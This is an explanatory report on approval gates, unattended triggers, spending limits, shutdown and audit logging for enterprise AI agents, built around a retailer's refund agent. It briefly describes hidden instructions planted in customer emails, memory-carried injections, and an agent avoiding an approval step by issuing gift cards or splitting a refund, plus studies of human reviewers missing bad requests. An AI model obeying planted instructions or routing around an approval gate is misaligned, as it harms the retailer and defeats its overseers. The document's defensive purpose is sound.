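| Agentforce | Setting on an action | Approval process that a flow starts |
| ServiceNow | Supervised mode for a tool | Approval in a flow |
| AWS | Form during a tool call (May 2026) | Step Functions callback (with AgentCore since June 2026) |
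| Google | Tool confirmation in ADK | Developers build it |

### What can go wrong after the request goes out

**The facts may change while the request waits.** Between Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning, the customer may get the money back through the card company, or a store may send a replacement television. The supervisor would then approve a refund that is no longer due, so both workflows above look up the order again just before paying. They should also pay the amount the supervisor saw in the saved request, not a new figure from the agent.

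**A retry can repeat a payment.** If the payment service pays $900 but its reply gets lost, the workflow records a failure and may try again, for a total of $1,800. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique ID that the workflow sends with every attempt at the same payment so that the service can detect and ignore repeats. This works only if the service supports such keys. The event that starts the agent can also arrive twice. *Autonomous Agents, Testing, and Publishing*, a guide to Copilot Studio, advises checking for an existing record with the same request ID before asking for approval.

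According to the same guide, an approval only authorizes the agent to attempt the action. If an approved payment then fails, the agent shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way.

**A summary can leave out details the approver needs.** A supervisor with 60 requests to clear will often read only the summary. In Microsoft's training exercise, the request sent to the manager shows the employee's name, the amount and the stated reason, but not the receipt, the date or the category, so the manager can approve €343 for "Team bonding" without seeing what the money bought.

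If a model writes the summary, text hidden in the complaint could influence it. A summary such as "Customer reports a cracked screen and requests $900" might also be accurate but omit that this is the customer's fourth cracked screen this year. The workflow should take the amount, delivery date and past refunds directly from the retailer's records, and label the complaint as the customer's version of events.

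**An agent can bypass an approval step if it has another way to compensate the customer.** A step in one refund flow doesn't cover a second tool that issues gift cards, or an old refund tool that nobody removed. Splitting a $900 refund into two $450 refunds would also avoid approval if each is below the threshold. The agent can do this without intending to evade anything. If the refund flow returns a message that a supervisor will answer tomorrow, an agent instructed to resolve complaints quickly might reasonably offer a $900 gift card today.

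### Can an administrator impose the step?

In most of these products, the person who builds the agent or workflow adds the approval. In Copilot Studio, a maker puts the approval into a flow, and the planned switch for tool calls applies to one tool in one agent. On ServiceNow, the builder chooses supervised mode for each tool. On AWS and in Google's ADK, a developer adds the approval in code. If the builder leaves the step out, the agent still works and probably runs faster.

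In Creatio, by contrast, administrators can write one confirmation policy that applies to every agent in the workspace, as well as policies for single agents.

On the other platforms, an administrator can get a similar result by controlling who can issue refunds. On AWS, only the approval workflow's role would have permission to call the payment service, and a permissions boundary would keep developers from granting that permission to their agents. In Copilot Studio, a data policy could limit makers to a refund service with the approval built in. Makers could still build whatever agents they liked, but every refund those agents issued would need approval.

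A validation rule in Salesforce or a business rule in ServiceNow could prevent a refund's status from changing to "paid" unless the record includes an approver's name. This works only if the payment depends on that record and agents don't have permission to fill in the approver's name.

A Dogwood policy on AgentCore can also require an approval before a refund, but the approval is valid for only 24 hours, so one given on Friday evening no longer counts on Monday.

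## How reliable is human approval at scale?

An approval step helps only if the supervisor notices the bad requests, but a busy agent can send hundreds of requests a day, almost all of them harmless. According to Mzekandaba, most organizations have people check each step an agent takes.

Garman calculates that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps if nobody corrects its errors. If someone checked every step and caught 80% of the errors, the effective error rate would fall to 0.02% and the chance of success would rise to about 82%. But at two minutes a step, checking one job would take 33 hours.

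### A day of refund requests

The figures in this example are invented. The retailer's agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, of which 10 (0.5%) are bad. A supervisor takes two minutes to review each refund and catches 80% of the bad ones. One refund in 20 is above $500. These large refunds average $900, the others average $60, and the share of bad refunds is the same in both groups.

| | No review | Review only refunds above $500 | Review everything |
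|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Reviewer time | 0 | 3.3 hours | 67 hours |
| Bad refunds that pass | 10 | 9.6 | 2 |
| Money lost | $1,020 | $660 | $204 |

Reviewing every refund would keep more than eight people busy all day, and two bad refunds would still pass. The $500 threshold cuts the work by 95% but lets through every bad refund below it.

It is still the better choice here. Each hour a supervisor spends on large refunds saves $108, while an hour on small ones saves about $7, which is less than the supervisor's wage. The retailer would do better to limit small refunds with fixed rules and check the log for patterns afterwards.

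The weakest number in the example is the 80%.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything without scrutiny.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In the refund example, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5% of requests.

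The closest operating data from business workflows comes from IT help desks. Fixify, which sells an automation platform, analyzed 17,929 agent-written plans from more than 40 companies between March and June 2026. Techstrong.it reports that analysts rejected about 23% of the proposed actions, and that the monthly rate fell from 27% to 16%. Fixify attributes the drop to agents' proposals coming closer to what analysts wanted. The analysts may also have become less careful, and it isn't possible to tell which from the rejection rate alone.

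In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the likeliest explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

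### How often people catch a bad action

Approval rates are a poor measure of missed errors, so researchers plant bad requests and count how many people catch. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from a simulated agent that handled email, documents and procurement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

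| Study | Reviewers in this comparison | How common bad requests were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 people who saw a plain prompt | 1 in 2 | 45% |
| *EduPanel* | Education experts | About 1 in 4 | 44% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

None of these groups reached 80%. If the retailer's supervisors reviewed every refund but caught only 13.6% of the bad ones, more than eight of the 10 bad refunds would still pass.

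Anthropic's figure is the most worrying, but it may be too pessimistic for a finance department because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Yan's figure has a different limitation in that it counts some harmless actions as "overreach." Nearly a third of the approvals were for a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

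The other three studies may overstate how reliably people catch bad requests, because bad requests were so common in them. People searching for something rare tend to miss it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies of simulated baggage screening in which people detected a smaller share of targets when targets appeared in 2% of trials than when they appeared in 50%. In the refund example, 0.5% of requests are bad.

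Human approval becomes less reliable in long sessions. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described the same decline in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, saying that reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

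### Automation bias

Besides fatigue, reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort. Many approval forms similarly make rejecting an action take more effort than approving it, because they require a written explanation to reject but only one click to approve.

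In the largest recent experiment on business decisions, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases and overruled a biased AI no more often than an unbiased one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The AI gave advice but took no actions, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

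Reviewers are much better at catching errors that are easy to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people work with a coding agent. The participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed defects that caused no error message, even though they felt confident in their checks. Similarly, a $900 refund for the wrong customer's television is harder to catch than a $90,000 refund for a television, because it looks like any other request.

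Some evidence is more favorable to human approval. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts doing familiar work. Where experts doing familiar work did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, although supervising tired them and narrowed their attention. A finance supervisor who knows the customers and answers for the losses may therefore do better than a paid tester, though nobody seems to have measured this for refunds.

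### Fewer requests

Too many approval prompts can lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the damage, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

However, Yan's experiment shows that asking less often isn't enough. One group set standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than a group asked about every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of the rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. The experiment doesn't establish why they approved more.

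A threshold helps the retailer by removing low-value requests from review under a fixed rule, which leaves few enough to read carefully. Four supervisors could review 25 of the 100 large refunds each, well short of the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst.

Amazon's Brandwine doubts that people can approve every action reliably, yet after a series of outages the company added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An expert who reviews a few important changes has a more manageable job than a user who answers prompts all day.

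### Better-informed requests

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval request, each on 20 people:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
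| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them seemed to help further, but the groups were small, so the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Neither version helped enough with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, and reviewers still approved 7 of 30 of these.

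More information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. At the rates in the last row, the retailer's supervisors would refuse about 14 of 100 legitimate large refunds, compared with 8 after a short description. The retailer should therefore have someone recheck refusals too.

Software can check some facts better than a supervisor can. In Fixify's data, 9.6% of executions failed even though analysts had decided what would run, and nearly half of those failures occurred because an account or other resource wasn't where the agent expected it. A supervisor can't see that in a plan, but a lookup before the agent sends the request could often detect it.

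### Two approvers

Two reviewers are seldom independent, which limits how much a second approval helps. If two supervisors each caught 80% of bad refunds independently, they would together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses did the second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse knew what the first had found, and these checks didn't significantly reduce medication errors.

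A second approver should therefore review the order and the complaint without seeing the first approver's decision. This doubles the reviewing time, so it makes sense only for the largest refunds. Sending the second approver a message like "Dana has approved this, please confirm" probably delays the refund without making the review much more reliable.

### Seeded test cases

Airports already test their baggage screeners by using software to insert images of guns or bombs into scans of real bags, then telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require these tests, which help identify weak screeners. They warn that unrealistic images could make the tests less effective.

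Planted cases may also improve detection by making targets less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments on this idea and reports a benefit from test targets with feedback. But the participants searched images, which is quite different from judging a complaint.

Fake requests would mainly help the retailer measure its supervisors' catch rate. In the example, a bad refund above $500 appears only every other day, and the retailer may never hear about the ones its supervisors miss. Five fake requests a day would give 100 results in 20 working days. If supervisors caught 80 of them, the true rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The fakes should resemble real mistakes, such as a refund on an order the retailer has already refunded, and the workflow must cancel any approved fake before it reaches the payment service.

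### Measured rejection rates

Rejection rates are easy to collect because the approval system already records every answer. They are ambiguous on their own, as Fixify's figures show, but it would be a clear warning if the rejection rate and the catch rate on planted cases both fell.

Review time is also easy to measure, but it can be a misleading sign of how thorough a review was. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which one reviewer of AI-made advertisements went from a median of 4.4 minutes per ad to 1.5, while the share of scenes they marked as showing the product wrongly fell from 25% to 12%. But longer reviews weren't always thorough. In reviews of at least 4.1 minutes done without an AI's findings, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes, while a majority of the same ads' reviewers marked 65%. A minimum reading time would therefore probably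 not be enough to ensure a thorough review.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend rotation, along with training and deliberate pauses. Both proposals are plausible, but neither paper tested them. A long run justifies rechecking some of the approvals, but it doesn't prove that the supervisor was careless. If 0.5% of requests should be rejected, there is about a 37% chance that 200 in a row contain none that should be.

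## What gates an agent that runs with no user present?

When a clerk asks an agent to issue a refund, the clerk can confirm the details. If the agent acts with the clerk's permissions, it can't do anything the clerk couldn't. An event trigger removes both safeguards. When a customer's email starts the agent at 2 a.m., nobody is there to confirm the refund, and no signed-in user's permissions limit what the agent can do. The company has to choose a run-as identity in advance, and that account needs enough authority for every email the agent is meant to handle.

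The email may also come from a stranger. In a chat, the retailer can ask for a one-time password before the agent looks at an order, but an email's text goes to the model without that check. Someone who has never bought anything can therefore decide when the agent runs and what it reads.

Running an agent on a schedule is a little safer because an outsider can't choose when it runs. But an agent that checks the complaints inbox at eight every morning still reads the same emails, including any hidden instructions.

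### Event triggers in Copilot Studio

Microsoft scheduled event triggers for general availability on March 24, 2025, according to the notice that Ferreira reposted in *Create automated copilots triggered by events*. The undated *Event trigger overview* from Microsoft describes how they work:

1. Something happens in a connected service. An email arrives, someone creates a file, or a set amount of time passes.
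2. The trigger puts details of the event into a "payload" and sends it to the agent as a message.
3. The model reads the payload and the maker's instructions, then chooses from the tools the maker has given it.
4. The agent runs those tools.

The maker can also write instructions into the payload. At the retailer, one message might then contain both the maker's "resolve this complaint" and a stranger's "refund this order twice", and the model has to determine which to follow. Microsoft advises makers to narrow what activates a trigger and to tell the agent how to handle the payload. Narrowing the trigger is more reliable.

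According to the same page, these triggers can use only the maker's credentials. For the agent to run unattended, every tool that requires a sign-in must also use the maker's credentials. Otherwise the agent asks an absent user to sign in and can't continue.

This pushes makers toward the riskiest choice of run-as identity. If the finance manager builds the complaints agent, every email that reaches the inbox starts it with the finance manager's authority. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* says makers see a warning about this before they publish, but they can publish anyway, and they may not know everything their account can access.

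Until the agent is published, the maker has to start each test by hand. After that, it reacts to every matching event, so a review before publication may be the last time anyone looks at it before it handles real complaints.

### Blocking event triggers

An administrator can block event triggers with a data policy on the connector named "Microsoft Copilot Studio", if the tenant allows that connector to be blocked. According to Microsoft, the same block stops makers from running automated evaluations that use an authenticated account. The retailer could keep this way of testing its agents by blocking the connector in production and leaving it available in a test environment.

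Microsoft says the block prevents makers from adding triggers, so an administrator should check separately that agents with existing triggers have stopped reacting to them.

Makers also can't add event triggers in an environment where the administrator has turned off solution-aware cloud flow sharing. That setting lets people share automated workflows, so turning it off to stop triggers would also disrupt that sharing.

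Microsoft plans to add a control that blocks agents from using their maker's credentials. Its July roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), gives August 2026 as the date for general availability but still lists the feature as in development. If an agent's trigger can use only the maker's credentials, the block would presumably stop all its unattended runs.

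### Persistent agents and other run-as identities

Microsoft has been adding alternatives to the maker's credentials. D365 Hub's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* gave June 2, 2025 as the date for triggers that run with an end user's credentials, but a later notice reposted by itelio put their public preview on July 30, 2026. Makers will also be able to share such agents with people who can run but not edit them, a feature that Microsoft's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) schedules for general availability in January 2027.

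With these triggers, an agent that watches a clerk's inbox can do only what the clerk could do. That restores one of the two missing safeguards, but there is still nobody to confirm the action. The triggers don't help much with the public complaints inbox, because the customers who write to it have no accounts in the retailer's tenant.

On October 15, 2026, Microsoft announced features for persistent agents, which can have their own accounts. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) describes agents that belong to the organization, outlast any one employee's time in a role and carry context from one piece of work to the next. An agent account includes a mailbox and a presence in Teams. buckleyPLANET's *Microsoft’s Agentic Push Is Starting to Look Like a Real Operating Model* (2026) gives November 2026 as the target for general availability.

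The idea is about a year older. In November 2025, Microsoft began a limited release of "agentic users" with their own email addresses and places in the organization chart, according to *Discover and create agentic users from Teams and M365 Agent Store*, a Microsoft notice.

| Whose permissions apply | Status | What this means for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's | Due for general availability in March 2025 | Every complaint starts an agent with the finance manager's authority |
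| An end user's | Due for public preview in July 2026 | An agent on a clerk's inbox has only the clerk's authority |
| The agent's own account | General availability targeted for November 2026 | An administrator can give the agent a narrow set of permissions |

A separate account is an improvement because an administrator can restrict it without affecting anyone else. But the account covers Microsoft 365, so the payment connector may still sign in with other credentials. The retailer should check which credentials the connector uses.

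Persistent agents also bring new risks. A mailbox gives people another way to send the agent text, including people outside the company if it accepts their mail. If the agent has memory, an instruction planted in an email on Monday could affect a refund on Thursday. An agent's permissions may also grow over time, and Microsoft recommends a narrow list of allowed connectors and actions to limit what the agent can reach even if that happens.

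### Automatic runs on ServiceNow

ServiceNow's ready-made workflows for IT tickets run by themselves only if the customer activates them after installation. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* (2025) says the customer must first duplicate the workflow, then activate the copy, every agent in it and its trigger. A company that wants staff to start the workflow by hand can leave the trigger off.

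These steps make it hard to start an unattended agent by accident, but each is a one-time decision. Once the trigger is on, nobody has to approve the runs that follow.

When an agent runs automatically, there is no user in the conversation, so ServiceNow uses a system session, according to its access-control documentation from September 2025. Role masking (now called role filtering) still limits the agent to the roles its builder approved, but there are no user roles to narrow that list further. The documentation doesn't specify which roles the system session has.

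The builder should therefore assume that the agent will have every role on the approved list. For the complaints agent, that list might include roles for reading orders and submitting refund requests, but not for issuing refunds.

### Review and autonomous modes in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs a company's systems on Microsoft's cloud, has a setting for whether it may act without approval. In Review mode, it proposes an action, such as restarting an application, and waits for one of its administrators to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports what it did.

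According to Microsoft's undated *Run Modes*, a new agent starts in Review mode, but new incident response plans and scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode. The agent's own mode applies only where a plan or task has none. An administrator who sees "Review" in the agent's settings might therefore assume that a scheduled task will wait for approval, but by default it won't.

Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data without asking for approval. An administrator can control those actions with Tool Access Policies, which set each tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny" and override the run mode.

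A non-administrator can't use the API to create a scheduled task with more autonomy than the agent's mode allows. This check applies only when the task is created, so if an administrator later moves the agent from Autonomous to Review, existing tasks keep the mode they had.

Administrators can gate an unattended agent by withholding a permission. According to Microsoft, an agent that lacks the permission for a change asks for temporary access on behalf of a user, even in Autonomous mode. The agent then can't make the change until somebody responds.

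Microsoft recommends using Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching triggers to Autonomous if people always approve their proposals. In experiments, people approve many bad requests, so a run of approvals is weak evidence that an agent is safe. A company should also check how the approved actions turned out.

### Events and schedules on the other platforms

In Salesforce, an automated flow can start an Agentforce agent when a record changes or at a set time. A stranger can cause a record change, because Salesforce can turn an incoming email or web form into a case record. Flows that start from a record change normally run in system context, so the permissions of the person who caused the change don't limit them. The administrator has to limit the agent's own account instead.

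On AWS, developers can use EventBridge, its event and scheduling service, to start a small program or a Step Functions workflow that calls the agent. A policy written for human users may not suit these runs. AWS's example rule that only John can process refunds would deny every refund the agent attempted in an overnight run, because John hasn't signed in. The developer would have to write the agent a separate permit, and that permit should be narrower than John's.

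EventBridge can also deliver the same event more than once, and by default it retries a failed delivery for up to 24 hours. The refund service therefore needs to detect requests it has already paid.

In Gemini Enterprise, employees can schedule agents they built in its no-code Agent Designer. Developers can use Google Cloud's scheduling and messaging services to start agents on the Agent Platform. Google's access policies suit unattended runs fairly well, because they can apply to the agent's own identity and don't require a signed-in user.

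### A $900 refund that starts with an email

Suppose the retailer lets the agent work overnight. It pays small refunds automatically, and a separate refund service, which the retailer's developers wrote, makes the payments. A customer emails at 2:10 a.m. about the cracked television:

1. The trigger reacts only to new mail in the complaints inbox and ignores automatic replies. Before the agent starts, a fixed step checks that the email contains a valid order number and comes from the address on that order. Anything else waits for an employee.
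2. The agent reads the complaint and asks the refund service for a refund. Its account can read orders and submit requests, but it has no access to the payment provider.
3. The refund service checks the order and holds the request because it is above the $500 limit. The agent tells the customer that a person will review it.
4. At 8:30 a.m., a supervisor approves. The service checks the order again and sends the money to the card that paid for the television.

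Microsoft's training module *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* teaches makers to start an agent from an Outlook inbox only under certain conditions. Checking the sender's address can't prove who wrote an email, because the address can be forged. Sending refunds only to the original card makes forgery much less useful, since the money goes to the real customer.

The retailer also limits automatic refunds to a total of $4,000 a night. On a normal night, the agent issues about 40 refunds averaging $60, or $2,400. These figures are invented, but they show how differently the controls affect three kinds of email:

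| Control | One request for $900 | 300 requests for $60 each | A hidden instruction to email out payroll files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted trigger | Lets it through if the sender matches the order | Stops senders who don't match an order | Stops it unless the sender matches an order |
| Narrow identity | Allows the request but no direct payment | Allows the requests | Stops it, because the agent can't read payroll |
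| $500 limit per order | Holds it | Lets them through | No effect |
| $4,000 limit per night | Holds it only if the total is too high | Holds them from the 67th onward | No effect |
| Approval step | A supervisor decides | A supervisor decides on those held | No effect |

The amount limit and the approval step hold the $900 refund, and the narrow identity keeps the agent from paying it some other way. The restricted trigger and the nightly limit do little in this case but matter a great deal when many small requests arrive.

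The 300 requests could cost $18,000 without the nightly limit, but with it the service pays only 66 of them, or $3,960, and holds the other 234. A supervisor who spent two minutes on each held request would need almost eight hours, so it would be better to notice the pattern and investigate the requests together.

### Limits on volume and spending

Vendors' usage limits mostly restrict how much computing an agent uses, not what it does with a company's money. Microsoft slows down agents whose triggers exceed its service quotas, and it bills each trigger payload as a message. A trigger that runs every ten minutes is billed as 144 messages a day, even if the agent has nothing to do.

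Companies pay for this use in Copilot Credits, which Microsoft pools across the tenant, according to buckleyPLANET. *Agent Governance Is a Team Sport* (Heil, 2026) reports that administrators can set credit spending policies in Agent 365. *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) lists greater control over costs among Copilot Studio's October updates.

A credit limit can contain a runaway agent. For example, if the complaints agent answers a customer's out-of-office message, the reply may trigger another automatic message, which starts the agent again. Without a limit, the two systems could exchange emails all night and use up credits that other agents need.

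But a credit limit wouldn't protect the refund budget. A run that pays out $900 may use no more credits than one that tells a customer when the shop opens. A limit strict enough to prevent large losses would probably first stop the agent from answering ordinary complaints.

The refund service is the best place for a limit on money because it can count every payment, whichever agent or email led to it. A running total in Dogwood would miss the 300 small refunds if each email started a new session.

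The retailer should also set separate refund limits for each order and for the whole night. A nightly limit alone would allow several refunds on the same television, and a per-order limit alone wouldn't stop an attack spread over hundreds of orders. If an attacker uses up the nightly limit, honest customers may have to wait, but the retailer can pay them in the morning.

### Stopping an agent that is already running

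Turning off a trigger prevents new runs, but it may not end one that has already begun. Stopping the current run doesn't help for long if the next email starts another. In an emergency, the retailer should stop the payments first and deal with the agent afterwards:

1. Make the refund service refuse requests from the agent, or withdraw the agent's access to it.
2. Turn off the trigger or schedule.
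3. Stop any current runs.
4. Check for waiting emails, pending approvals and automatic retries before turning anything back on.

On AgentCore, an administrator can block refunds with a policy that forbids the refund tool, which takes effect within seconds. Disabling the EventBridge rule stops new events from reaching the agent, and developers can end an agent's session. An administrator can deactivate an Agentforce agent and the flow that starts it, or suspend an agent in Gemini Enterprise. A company should test whether suspension also cancels scheduled runs.

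A company that uses several platforms may eventually be able to use a single system to cut off its agents. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced a preview that gives connected agents from Agentforce, AgentCore, Google and ServiceNow an identity in Entra, which administrators can use to revoke an agent's access. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December.

Revoking the Entra identity can stop only access that depends on it. If an Agentforce agent reaches the payment service with a key stored in Salesforce, the key will probably keep working. The maker's credentials cause a similar problem in Copilot Studio. To stop the agent, the administrator may have to disable the finance manager's connection, which could break other agents that use it.

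Someone also has to notice the problem, and Microsoft Defender's check on Copilot Studio tool calls, which Directions on Microsoft (2026) listed as in preview, can help. According to Heil, alerts may not reach the Defender portal if the company hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to it. Heil adds that the security team sees the alert while the IT department knows the agent, so the two teams need to agree in advance who will turn the agent off.

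At 2:30 a.m., both teams may be asleep, so the refund service should be able to stop itself. For example, it could hold all payments once it receives three times the usual number of requests in an hour. An employee can look at the requests in the morning and decide whether to restart the service.

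## What do audit logs record, and what can they prove?

On Wednesday morning, a finance clerk at the retailer notices that the complaints agent paid $900 on Tuesday for a television the company had already refunded. To find out what happened, an investigator needs six things:

| Needed | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The email or chat message that started the run | Whether the customer asked for the refund or a hidden instruction did |
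| Version and instructions | The agent's settings on Tuesday | Whether someone had just changed the agent |
| Tool call and inputs | issue_refund, the order number and 900 | Whether the model picked the wrong order or amount |
| Run-as identity | The account that the payment service accepted | Why the agent was able to pay |
| Rule or approver | The policy or supervisor that let the call through | Whether a gate failed or there wasn't one |
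| Result | The payment reference | Whether the money left, and how many times |

On all five platforms, the investigator has to assemble these from several records. Most of the vendors' documentation on logging is undated.

### Microsoft's four records

The main audit log is in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. According to Microsoft, it records the time, user and transcript ID of each conversation with a Copilot Studio agent, but not the text. The log's general format for AI products, which Microsoft describes on a separate page, also has fields for the agent's version, the model, the files or emails the agent used, and any policy that blocked access to one of them.

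Those fields cover blocked access better than permitted actions. Microsoft's examples of resources are files, messages and similar items, not payments, so the entry might show that the agent talked to someone but not that it issued a refund. Microsoft also lists a Microsoft 365 license for the user as a prerequisite. The retailer's customers don't have one, so conversations in its public chat may be missing from the log.

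Purview also logs changes to agents, such as publishing a new version or editing a component. These records could show that a maker edited the refund agent on Monday. Since late 2025, Purview has also covered administrators' actions in the Microsoft 365 admin center, according to a notice from Microsoft (2025). But it shows only some of the agents that people create, according to a Microsoft support article. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) also found that some documented events went unlogged in 2025 and that two were still inconsistent in March 2026. The retailer should therefore keep its own dated copy of the instructions each time it publishes the agent.

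Copilot Studio records the conversation itself in a transcript, which it saves to Dataverse by default. According to Microsoft, transcripts leave out answers that draw on SharePoint, and Copilot Studio doesn't create transcripts for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents or developer environments. Administrators can turn off saving, and nobody can recover conversations that took place while it was off.

Dataverse also has an audit log of changes to business records. Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing* describes entries that show who changed a field, when, and what the old value was. An administrator has to turn auditing on for the environment, and it must also be on for the table and the column. If the retailer keeps refunds in a Dataverse table, the log could show the status changing from "requested" to "paid". If the agent calls an outside payment service without changing a Dataverse record,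 the log will have no entry for that call.

Agent 365 comes closest to recording the tool call. According to Microsoft, it logs the name, inputs, output and times for each tool that a Copilot Studio agent runs, along with the person the agent was acting for. In Microsoft's example, an agent calls a weather service, and the log includes the inputs "Seattle, WA" and "C". For the refund, an investigator might find the order number and the amount.

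The same page lists some important omissions. Agent 365 captures only sessions in which the user has signed in, so it may not record a customer who proves their identity with a one-time password in a public chat. It shortens long inputs and outputs. It also leaves out agents that serve several tenants and agents with names longer than 42 characters, such as "Customer Complaints and Refunds Agent (Europe)", which has 46.

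Agent 365 became generally available on May 1, 2026, but its coverage of agents that use their own credentials was still in preview at the time (Microsoft, 2026). The retailer's overnight agent would be one of those agents. The approval flow stores the supervisor's approval separately, and none of the four records is an obvious place to find it.

### Salesforce's two traces

Agentforce keeps one trace of the conversation and another of the back-end software. Salesforce (2026) explains that the conversation trace includes the user's message, the choice of subagent and the reply. The back-end trace includes calls to the model, automated flows and custom code, with their timing. A shared trace ID connects the two.

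The second trace matters most when something fails halfway. In Salesforce's example, an action didn't receive an expected result, and the agent carried on anyway. The conversation trace alone would show that the action failed, but not whether the flow had run or reached the database. With only that trace, the retailer might not be able to tell a payment that never happened from one that went through but whose confirmation was lost.

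Salesforce says it structures conversation data down to single turns, including the planner's decisions, the inputs and outputs of actions, and errors. Salesforce's *New skill* (2026) announced a tool in June that combines one session's transcript, actions, tool calls and audit records. The tool requires Data Cloud, Salesforce's data platform, which was renamed Data 360 in October 2025. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes how to export a session as a single file. This export is still in beta, but it is probably the most convenient starting point that any of the five platforms offers an investigator.

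According to Salesforce, a separate product called Shield Event Monitoring shows which records and fields an agent retrieved and its use of custom code and APIs. In this case, it could show whether the agent retrieved the record of the order's earlier refund. An older log, Setup Audit Trail, records administrators' changes to settings.

Salesforce also stores audit data on requests to its AI models and the models' responses, along with content-quality scores and user feedback. It introduced this data model before Agentforce existed (Salesforce, 2024). Salesforce notes that administrators can pause collection, which leaves a gap in reports for that period.

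### AWS, Google and ServiceNow

AWS has the clearest record of which rule allowed an action. AWS says AgentCore's policy engine logs every decision through CloudWatch, its monitoring service. If a $900 refund went through despite the retailer's $500 limit, this log should show how the engine decided.

AWS CloudTrail records which identity used AWS's own functions and when. By default, it covers changes to settings, such as an edit to an agent or a policy. High-volume operations, which AWS calls data events, appear only if the customer turns on logging for them. An investigator may therefore find the edit that loosened a refund policy but not the refunds that followed.

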